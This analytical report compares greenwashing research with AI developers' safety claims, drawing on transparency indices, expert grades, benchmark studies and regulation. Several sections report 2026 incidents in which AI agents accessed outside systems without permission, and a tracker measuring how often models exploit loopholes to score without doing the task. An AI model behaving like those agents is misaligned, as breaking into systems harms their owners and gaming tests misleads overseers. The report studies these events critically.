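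*Firm Commitments*, since published in *Management Science*, still concludes that companies cut emissions after committing but that the effect on total corporate emissions has been small. There are too few yearly totals to draw a stronger conclusion. In the 2021 version, total emissions grew slightly more slowly in years when commitments grew faster, but Kacperczyk's 2025 slides, with data to 2024, show a positive correlation of 0.32 between the two.

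*Behind Schedule*, by Aldy, Bolton and colleagues, measures companies' progress before their target deadlines. It compares the yearly emissions cuts each company made with the cuts needed to follow a straight line from its starting emissions to its target. Of the large and medium-sized US companies studied, 72% were behind when measured over ten years, and 56% were behind over the latest three. The three-year figure is the fairer test because the ten-year average probably includes years before some of the companies had made a pledge.

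Companies with fast-growing sales tended to fall further behind their targets, according to Kacperczyk, much as growing electric utilities tended to overstate their emissions cuts. Companies with distant targets fell behind by less, but this doesn't make distant targets more credible, because spreading the same cut over more years reduces the cut required each year.

### Targets that somebody has checked

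The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which CDP and three other organisations founded, assesses whether a company's target is consistent with international climate goals. A company first signs a letter promising to set a target, then has 24 months to submit one for validation. By January 2026, more than 10,000 companies had validated targets, according to SBTi (2026).

Validation seems to distinguish more serious companies from less serious ones. Bolton and Kacperczyk found that companies with worse press coverage than others in their industry were more likely to report a target to CDP, which had looser criteria. Companies that joined SBTi tended to have better coverage, though this result was only borderline significant. The contrast resembles the one between soft and hard disclosure.

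Evidence on whether companies cut emissions after setting targets is encouraging but unsettled. Coqueret, Giroux and Qiu (2026), in *The anatomy of decarbonizing firms*, report that adopting a science-based target causes companies to reduce emissions. Bolton and Kacperczyk found a reduction around the first year but not at three years. However, they could follow few companies for that long, because SBTi accepted its first companies in 2014 and the study's data end in 2019.

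Validation assesses a company's plans, so a company can still miss an approved target. NewClimate Institute's *To make progress on climate, we need to hold companies to account* argues that the system rewards ambition over action and that targets often contain loopholes even when SBTi or a similar body has validated them.

The institute's assessments are much harsher than SBTi's. Carbon Market Watch's *No corporation gets top marks for its climate strategy* (2025) reports that none of the 20 large technology, fast fashion, food and carmaking companies in the 2025 Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor earned even the midpoint grade. The institute produced the Monitor with Carbon Market Watch, which campaigns for stricter regulation. The grades depend on the assessors' judgement, and a sample of 20 large companies can't show how typical companies behave.

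The 2024 edition covered 51 companies and found a median planned emissions cut of about 30% by 2030, below its estimate of the 43% needed, according to Trellis' *Steeper corporate emissions cuts needed*. A company that openly promises a 30% cut and delivers it may be doing too little for the climate, but it hasn't misled anyone unless it presents the target as sufficient.

### The retreat of 2025 and 2026

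The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which began in 2021 with UN backing, asked its members to align their loans and investments with net zero by 2050. It had nearly 150 members at its peak but began losing them in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) reports that some American lawmakers alleged that membership broke competition law. The remaining members voted to close the alliance in October 2025. A similar initiative for asset managers had suspended its activities earlier that year, shortly after BlackRock left, according to ESG Dive (2025).

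Companies can leave a climate alliance without dropping their targets. Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* reports that Wells Fargo abandoned its 2030 and 2050 targets but that the other five major US banks kept theirs. The campaign group considers the remaining targets too weak and says that banks have continued to finance new fossil fuel projects.

The next table adds BP's earlier change, which Aldy and colleagues describe, and several cases from DevelopmentAid's *Corporate climate scorecard 2025*.

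| Company | Earlier target | Change |
|---|---|---|
| BP | Cut oil and gas production by 40% by 2030 | Lowered the cut to 25% in February 2023 |
| Wells Fargo | Net zero by 2050, with interim goals for 2030 | Dropped both |
| JBS, a meat producer | Net zero by 2040 | Said the pledge was "never a promise" |
| PepsiCo | A reusable packaging target for 2030 | Cancelled it |
| Unilever | Halve its use of virgin plastic by 2025 | Now aims for a 30% cut by 2026 |

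The PepsiCo and Unilever targets concern packaging, so they are weaker evidence of a retreat on climate. JBS's case is closer to greenwashing, because its 2040 pledge could be taken as a commitment and the company now denies that it was one.

Meanwhile, the number of US companies with net-zero targets rose by 9% in the year to September 2025, according to the Blavatnik School of Government, which contributes to the Net Zero Tracker. Tonello reports in *Emission Impossible* that 84% of S&P 500 companies have climate goals. But a count of companies with targets doesn't fall when one of them weakens its target, so it could miss much of a retreat.

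### Accountability, imitation and investors

Weak accountability is the best-supported explanation for empty pledges. Companies gained attention by setting targets for 2020 and faced no detectable penalty for missing them. BP's share price even rose after it weakened its target, though it also reported very high profits at the time. Still, most companies with a 2020 target say they met it. Weak accountability makes empty pledges possible, but it doesn't explain why some companies keep theirs.

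Some evidence suggests that companies also imitate one another. Bolton and Kacperczyk found that a company was more likely to commit when a larger share of its industry had done so the year before. As in other studies of peer effects, pressure on the whole industry could produce the same pattern. The collapse of the banking alliance may also reflect imitation. Kacperczyk suggests that coalitions of investors and lenders can fall apart once their leading members leave, and departures from the alliance did spread from American to Canadian banks. But the American banks all faced the same political threat, so they could have left together without copying one another.

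Bolton and Kacperczyk conclude that pressure from institutional shareholders leads companies to make climate commitments, but their results on ownership concentration are mixed. Companies with more concentrated institutional ownership were more likely than others in their industry to report a commitment to CDP, yet a given company became less likely to report one as its ownership grew more concentrated.

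Jiang and colleagues found that companies' shares fell by an average of 0.235%, relative to what market movements would predict, in the days around a climate target announcement. That is a loss of $23.5 million for a company worth $10 billion. The fall was larger for companies with more credible disclosure, such as those whose emissions data had an external audit. Investors seem to treat a credible target as a cost, which fits Kim and Lyon's explanation of why some utilities understated their emissions cuts.

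### Sincere targets that fail

A missed target doesn't prove that the company was insincere. Aldy and colleagues point out that companies decarbonise gradually, by replacing old plants as they wear out, and can't foresee new technology, regulations or wars over several decades. In 2028, a steelmaker that plans to replace its only furnace in 2029 will be far behind a straight-line path to its 2030 target, but it could still meet the target.

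A company that sincerely plans to cut its emissions can also miss its target because it grows. DevelopmentAid says that growth in AI has outweighed the climate gains of large technology companies, several of which have net-zero targets for 2030. This growth explains why their emissions rose but only partly excuses it, because the companies chose to expand. NewClimate Institute acknowledges that growth can help the climate when a cleaner company takes customers from dirtier rivals.

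Aldy and colleagues try to distinguish bad luck from overpromising by comparing how far companies fell behind their targets. The shortfalls varied widely, even within industries, whereas a common shock such as an energy crisis should set companies back by similar amounts. The researchers therefore conclude that many companies promised too much. But companies can also have bad luck individually, for instance when a supplier fails or a local authority refuses a permit. And overpromising may reflect the optimistic bias that Delmas and Burbano describe rather than an intention to mislead.

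Punishing every missed target could make matters worse, because cautious managers would set easier targets or none. A company that aims for a 50% cut and achieves 40% has done more than one that aims for 10% and achieves it, but only the first has missed its target. Aldy and colleagues propose allowing for exceptional events in pledges while linking executives' pay or the company's borrowing costs to the results.

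Jiang and colleagues found that companies whose shares fell more when they announced a target later reduced their emissions intensity more, as one would expect if investors could recognise a serious commitment. Among companies whose shares fell, only those that tied executives' pay to ESG goals later made significant reductions. This evidence on pay is promising, but these companies may have been more committed from the start, so the bonuses didn't necessarily cause the cuts.

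## AI developers' safety claims compared with their record

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, often present themselves as careful about safety. Critics accuse some of them of safety-washing, or presenting a company or its work as safer than the evidence supports. Before researchers look for its drivers, they need to know whether developers' claims overstate their record.

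An AI developer's safety claims are harder to check than an electric utility's reported emissions cuts, which Kim and Lyon could compare with the utility's fuel records. Safety has no unit like the tonne, and much of it concerns accidents that haven't happened. The closest measures are whether a company keeps its promises, how much it documents, how outside experts grade it, and how its models behave in tests and in incidents. The first two mostly count what companies publish, so they resemble the disclosure scores in greenwashing research, without the performance scores those are compared with.

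### Promises with and without deadlines

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies using only what each had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed on 76% of the items, and the whole team settled the rest.

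The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%), and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI, took the top six places.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments, because only one of the eight required public reporting. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but that is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%.) Some of these companies may protect their weights well but disclose little about it to avoid helping thieves.

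A high score doesn't prove good conduct either. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images only because they don't make models that produce them. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers also can't tell what the companies would have done without the commitments.

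All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but OpenAI, the top scorer, missed the points for reporting its models' limitations and appropriate uses. This looks like selective disclosure, though a company may miss a point only because its published documents have too little detail to satisfy the scorers.

Promises with a deadline are easier to judge. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with California's attorney general that within a year its nonprofit foundation would add a director who didn't also sit on the for-profit company's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, argues that this met the minimum requirement but not the intent, since nine of the foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards. A researcher who counted kept promises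 would record a success, just as one who counted climate targets would credit a company that set an easy one.

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. By November, the commentator Zvi's *AI #195* had described the evaluators as "somewhat embedded", which suggests OpenAI had acted on the pledge, but perhaps not fully.

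### How much developers document

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about building a model, the model itself and its use. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the average of 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36.

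The fall since 2024 is hard to interpret. The researchers changed many of the indicators, so Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advises caution in comparing the two years. They also added companies, including xAI, that pulled the average down. In 2024 every company in the index submitted its own report, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information for six of them. Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher. Mistral, which didn't submit one in 2025, lost 37 points. But Meta lost 29 and OpenAI 14, so missing reports can't explain the whole fall. Some companies also stopped disclosing facts they had published before. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for computing power and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

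The index gives better evidence about what kind of information companies leave out. Developers test their main models extensively and usually publish the results, but they say much less about their methods. None adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with the tests. Readers need this information to judge the results, because a model trained on the test questions can get a misleadingly high score.

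The index and the White House study share two authors and a similar method, yet they rank companies very differently. IBM leads the index but met only 53% of the White House indicators, while OpenAI led the White House study but scored below average on the index. Even when researchers measure only disclosure, which companies appear to be safety-washing depends on which disclosures they count.

### Grades from outside experts

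The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to judge conduct as well as disclosure. The institute, a think tank that campaigns on the dangers of AI, gathered public documents and survey answers on 37 indicators for nine companies. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades. The index uses evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, before that summer's incidents.

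The grades in the next table come from the Future of Life Institute's two-page scorecard. The last column shows the information sharing grade minus the current harms grade, using the American grade scale, where an A is 4 and an F is 0. This difference is a crude, unstandardised version of the score gap that environmental researchers use.

| Developer | Overall | Information sharing | Current harms | Difference |
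|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | B- | +0.6 |
| OpenAI | C | B- | C | +0.7 |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | C | +0.7 |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | +0.6 |
| Z.ai | D- | D | C- | −0.7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | C- | −0.7 |
| xAI | F | D | F | +1.0 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | D- | 0 |
| Mistral | F | D- | F | +0.7 |

On this measure, xAI has the widest gap even though it shares little information, because an F for harms automatically widens the gap. OpenAI and Mistral have the same gap, though they publish very different amounts of information. The score gap is no better a measure for AI developers than it is for polluters.

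Companies that share more information also tend to get better grades in other areas, as voluntary disclosure theory predicts. But the experts who graded them relied partly on what the companies told them. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer the survey, so their grades may partly reflect their failure to respond. Mistral said the framework doesn't suit its approach, which is to release models that anyone can download and modify.

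The index also contains the most direct accusation of safety-washing, that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI reassure the public with messages that diverge from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. General Electric's advertising and lobbying contradicted each other in the same way. However, the institute's summary gives no count of statements that proved misleading, and the experts' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't check how widely the panel shared this view.

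Companies have also withdrawn promises. The institute finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. All four have weakened or dropped pledges to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding. A company that openly changes its policy isn't misleading anyone about its present conduct, but it may have earned trust earlier with a commitment it didn't keep.

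### Safety scores that rise with capability

Developers often cite benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) as evidence that a new model is safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argued that many of these benchmarks mainly measure how capable a model is. A company could then train a larger model and advertise its higher "safety" score as progress on safety.

The paper combines the results of 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models. This score accounts for about 71% of the variation in the models' results on those tests. The paper then calculates how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matches their ranking on capability. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. All the safety benchmarks are scored so that higher means safer.

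| Benchmark | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
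| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The first four benchmarks correlate with capability at least as strongly as ordinary capability tests correlate with one another (0.68 on average). More capable models did worse on the last two. QuALITY is on the list because researchers use it to study how people could supervise models more capable than themselves.

The improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is safer in that respect, just as a utility's emissions do fall in a recession, but neither is evidence of extra effort. Ren and colleagues also caution that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. Their clearest example of misuse is a version of a bias test called BBQ. Its creators included that version only for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported scores on it as a safety result.

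A later paper, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), complicates the argument. It tested models released in 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. Three of the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, came first at not completing harmful tasks and last at recognising when another agent's behaviour was harmless. A program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the benchmark that tests such judgements, higher than five real models.

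The link with capability also depended on the scoring method. It was strong when the score rewarded models for spotting unsafe behaviour, and weak when it rewarded them only for recognising safe behaviour. Each model was run only once per benchmark, so small differences in rank mean little. But with rankings this unstable, a developer could make almost any model look good by choosing which result to publish. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, likewise finds that safety and capability are only partly correlated. It also finds that safety-specific training helped more than greater capability alone would predict, so some safety gains do reflect deliberate work. *Frontier Lag* (2026) uses the original argument as a template for checking claims about what AI models can do.

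Tests by outsiders reduce the problem of developers choosing which results to report. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a public tracker with 17 benchmarks that the company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One benchmark measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases, two Anthropic models in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Two other Google models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, so a single company's record can be uneven. Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself, but its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

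Researchers could use such a tracker to compare a developer's published figure for a model with an outsider's figure for the same model and behaviour.

### Who disclosed the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from several companies accessed computer systems without permission. How this became public varied by company.

| Developer | Incident | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents in a test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and had said so publicly by 22 July |
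| Anthropic | Models broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests | Anthropic disclosed it unprompted on 30 July |
| Google | An agent reached outside systems | Google confirmed it in September, after press reports |
| OpenAI | Agents reached Australia's Medicare portal | OpenAI was late in telling the Australian government |

Whether a late announcement counts as selective disclosure depends on when the company found out. According to Anadolu Agency's report of Anthropic's announcement, the tests dated back to April. If staff knew about the break-ins then, Anthropic promoted its models for months while hiding a failure, but if they discovered them in July, the company reported them quickly. The announcement came eight days after OpenAI's admission, when other developers could expect hard questions about their own agents.

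OpenAI had less choice about disclosing the Hugging Face incident, because the victim had already made it public. Its delay in reporting the Medicare incident is more serious for the people affected, because a government can't check for damage it doesn't know about. The delay would also be selective disclosure if OpenAI was reassuring the public about its agents in the meantime. Google's late confirmation could mean that it hides failures until somebody exposes them, or that it hadn't finished investigating.

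Counting admitted incidents would be a poor way to rank developers, because a company that records its agents' actions carefully will find more break-ins than one that doesn't. Such a ranking may penalise the companies that monitor themselves best.

Some disclosures hurt the company that made them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, an independent evaluation group, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Developers also publish unfavourable results in system cards, the reports on a model's abilities and risks released alongside it. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 card for Mythos 5 that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The Future of Life Institute graded Alibaba D- but credits it with being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

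These admissions are hard to reconcile with the idea that developers simply hide bad news, but they aren't all equally good evidence of candour. When a company warns that its model is dangerous, it also advertises that the model is powerful. It gets no such benefit from admitting that its agents broke into somebody else's computers, so that admission is stronger evidence.

### Which developer is the brown firm?

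Of the nine graded companies, xAI comes closest to Delmas and Burbano's brown firm with green talk. It received an F from the experts and tied for last place on transparency. Its model exploited loopholes in half of Gray Swan's tests, and the Future of Life Institute names it among the companies whose reassuring messages don't match their conduct. But xAI's silence probably lowered its grades, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse on the same loophole test. The evidence that xAI talks favourably about its safety rests mainly on one sentence in the index, so it is a plausible but unproven example.

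DeepSeek has a similarly poor grade, but there is little evidence here that it advertises its safety, so it looks more like a silent brown firm. The index describes Mistral's leaders, by contrast, as playing down the risks of advanced AI. People who believe them may worry too little about Mistral's models, even if the company never calls itself safer than its rivals.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fit Lyon and Maxwell's account better. They have both good and bad news, publish a great deal of it and choose much of what to include. They are cleaner than their competitors, with the best grades of the nine companies, but the highest grade any of them received for preparing for catastrophic risks was a D+. Whether they count as brown therefore depends on whether they are compared with other developers or with what the experts think the technology requires. By the experts' standard, every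 developer is brown, and any that advertises its safety meets the definition of a greenwasher.

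## Which drivers of greenwashing also act on AI developers

AI developers face some of the same pressures as the companies studied in greenwashing research. Rules on their safety claims have been weak, and competition affects what they promise. There is much less evidence that investors or customers reward those claims, and most explanations of greenwashing depend on such a reward.

Scholars who compare the two fields have mostly reasoned by analogy. In *From Greenwashing to Machinewashing* (2022), Peter Seele and Mario Schultz adapt greenwashing research to misleading communication and action about the ethics of AI systems. Ben Wagner argues in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018) that companies can promote ethical principles to avoid binding rules, a practice often called ethics-washing. To test these hypotheses, researchers would need a reliable measure of how far each developer's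 claims exceed its record, and probably more companies than the nine that the Future of Life Institute graded.

The ratings below therefore describe how well each driver of greenwashing applies to AI developers, not whether it causes safety-washing. A counterpart is "clear" if the pressure visibly acts on AI developers in the way the explanation of greenwashing requires, "partial" if the evidence supports only some of that explanation, and "unsupported" if there is little or no evidence.

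### Rules on safety claims

Delmas and Burbano consider weak regulation the main driver of greenwashing, although studies of rule changes have found mixed results. In the United States, AI developers' safety claims have long fallen under the same general ban on deceptive practices that the Federal Trade Commission applied to Kmart's "biodegradable" plates.

A more specific California rule, in effect since 1 January 2026, bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, which is about $1 million every eight minutes. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers frontier developers,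 takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union can impose much larger fines. According to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion.

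The Commission's AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of information requests. One asked about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. (Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August.)

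On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about break-ins by their agents. Developers must report such incidents to the AI Office. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the two companies had done so, but that the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

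These European rules resemble compulsory carbon reporting more than a ban on misleading advertising. But AI developers send their incident reports to a regulator, so the reports are less useful than published carbon figures to outsiders checking what companies tell the public. Enforcement isn't assured either. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in November to back full enforcement.

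American authorities are investigating the claims themselves. The FTC is examining possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that in October the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on incidents and safeguards and for some of their marketing materials. The agency did not say whether it had found any violations when it confirmed the investigation, according to Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

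Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it had misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety. They want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI says it has introduced protections for younger users. The complaints mostly concern children and vulnerable adults, so even if the states win, the cases might have little effect on what developers say about catastrophic risks.

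In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord promising internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary and adds no penalty; President Trump called it "morally" binding. News of the FTC investigation came a day after the signing (Ruberry 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). An accord like this could serve the purpose Wagner describes, but some AI executives have also asked for government intervention, which fits his argument less well.

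Weak regulation is a driver that clearly applied to AI developers' claims before 2026, but it is becoming less relevant. Its effect will be hard to measure because the leading developers mostly came under the new rules at the same time, leaving few companies for comparison. Researchers could instead compare different claims by the same company. California's rule covers statements about catastrophic risk but not, for example, statements about whether a chatbot is suitable for teenagers. If the rule works, only the statements about catastrophic risk should become more careful.

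### Competitors

Alves found that American companies copy their peers' social and environmental practices. Most of the evidence that greenwashing itself spreads comes from China. Competitors' influence on AI developers is unusually easy to see because the developers have written it into their safety policies.

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its February 2026 policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

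These clauses address the real risk that a careful company that stops work may lose the market to a careless one. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned investors that its rivals might not adopt similar safety measures. But if every developer waits for the others, none will pause. A company also gets credit for having a safety policy even if competition later releases it from the costly part.

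An openly stated condition doesn't mislead anyone who reads it, but people may hear only a simpler version that leaves it out. On 19 November, when Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe. He added that it would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

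In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found a narrower commitment in the company's prospectus, which described its business and risks to investors. In his reading, Anthropic will accept evaluators working inside the company but won't otherwise slow down unless the whole industry does. Both statements could be sincere, because a company can delay one unsafe model without giving up its competitive position. But a listener could easily conclude that Anthropic had promised more than its written policy requires.

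Competitors can also copy promises that make developers more open. When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match him. Altman may have agreed with the idea or worried that OpenAI would look bad if it refused. Even a developer that copies a promise for selfish reasons can end up under real supervision, so researchers should look at what the evaluators can see, whether they can publish without permission, and whether they stay after public attention fades.

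Developers have another reason to care about their rivals' conduct. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Similarly, in the environmental experiment on spillovers, one brand's greenwashing hurt other brands' green products.

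Competition clearly acts on AI developers too, because they openly tie their commitments to what rivals do. They visibly copy rivals' commitments or relax their own, but there is no good evidence yet that one developer's exaggerations lead others to exaggerate.

### Investors

In Cartellier and colleagues' model, companies exaggerate how green they are because some investors prefer green companies. For the same explanation to apply to AI developers, some investors would have to prefer safe developers, and there is little sign that many do.

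Anthropic's share offering is the best evidence so far, but it is ambiguous. The company sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had set earlier in the month, and they closed their first day 17% higher (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was also $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year before (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*), so investors had an obvious reason to buy the shares whatever they thought of its safety record.

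Anthropic did present its values to these investors. Its founders wrote that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. The prospectus also devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which also develops AI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risks. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk section was 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

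A company trying to look safe probably wouldn't publish a long list of dangers, but such a list isn't necessarily a sign of candour. Companies routinely list many risks before selling shares, partly because shareholders can sue over omissions. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers the risks to investors but includes little on the risks to everyone else.

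Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger of the technology and the company's willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, Anthropic understated its commitment to safety for an audience that might see it as an expense. Kim and Lyon explained understatement by American utilities the same way.

Some coverage of Anthropic's IPO treated safety as a constraint on the business. HeadTopics' *Anthropic’s Record-Breaking IPO Highlights the AI Giant’s Worst Enemy* raises the possibility that Anthropic could prioritize safety so much that it stunts its own growth. It reports that Amodei told investors that developing safeguards was the limiting factor in deploying the company's models.

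Public shareholders can't easily force a change of policy, because the founders control 50.1% of the vote. But these shareholders can affect the share price and the cost of raising money. Both matter a great deal to the company, which has about $895 billion of commitments for computing power and other infrastructure, and $132 billion in cash and short-term investments.

There is only partial evidence that investors are a driver among AI developers too. They put commercial pressure on developers, but this seems at least as likely to make a company play down its costly safety work as to exaggerate it. Now that Anthropic is listed, researchers could measure how its share price responds when it delays a model for safety reasons. They would have to account for the possibility that investors also see the delay as a sign that the model is unusually powerful.

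### Customers

Experiments on environmental advertising show that green images can improve people's opinion of a brand. There is no comparable evidence that safety claims win customers for AI developers.

Anthropic's sales show at most that a reputation for caution doesn't drive many customers away. The number of customers spending at least six figures a year grew twelvefold, and the company's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use doesn't seem to have slowed growth much, according to HeadTopics. But customers may have bought its models because they write good code. Mowshowitz attributes weaker third-quarter growth largely to the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals', which suggests its safety reputation did little to protect sales.

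The word "safety" also covers things that customers value differently. A bank has a private reason to pay for a model that won't leak its data. It has much less reason to pay for a lower chance of a worldwide catastrophe, because other people would get nearly all the benefit. The same difference exists between organic food, which shoppers may buy for their own health, and paper from a cleaner mill.

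Large business customers also depend less on claims than ordinary shoppers do. Two clients provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Customers of that size can test a model before committing to it. Individual users can't easily do this, but they may influence their employers. Anthropic told investors that people who like its chatbot, Claude, promote it at work.

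Developers seem to believe that a safe image has commercial value. Anthropic warned that safety failures could hurt its brand, and the eight states allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people. But a company's belief isn't evidence that customers respond. Researchers could test this by asking business buyers to choose between offers with randomly varied prices, abilities and safety claims, then repeating the exercise with independent test results attached. Without such an experiment or suitable sales data, the claim that customer demand drives safety-washing remains unsupported.

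### Scrutiny

According to Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, outside scrutiny makes environmentally damaging firms less likely to disclose selectively. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, however, scrutiny also leads some firms to say nothing. AI developers now face scrutiny from many critics, including their own employees.

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Amodei responded with an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown and for embedded evaluators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). An employee's criticism seems to have changed what the company said, and probably what it did, since outsiders gained some access. METR later reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI.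 That is awkward for a company that had just called for a slowdown, although faster development isn't in itself a safety failure.

Advocacy groups have also sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. But outsiders depend on the companies for much of their evidence. Unlike a campaigner looking at a polluted river, an evaluator needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. Incidents are easiest to discover when an AI agent damages systems outside the company.

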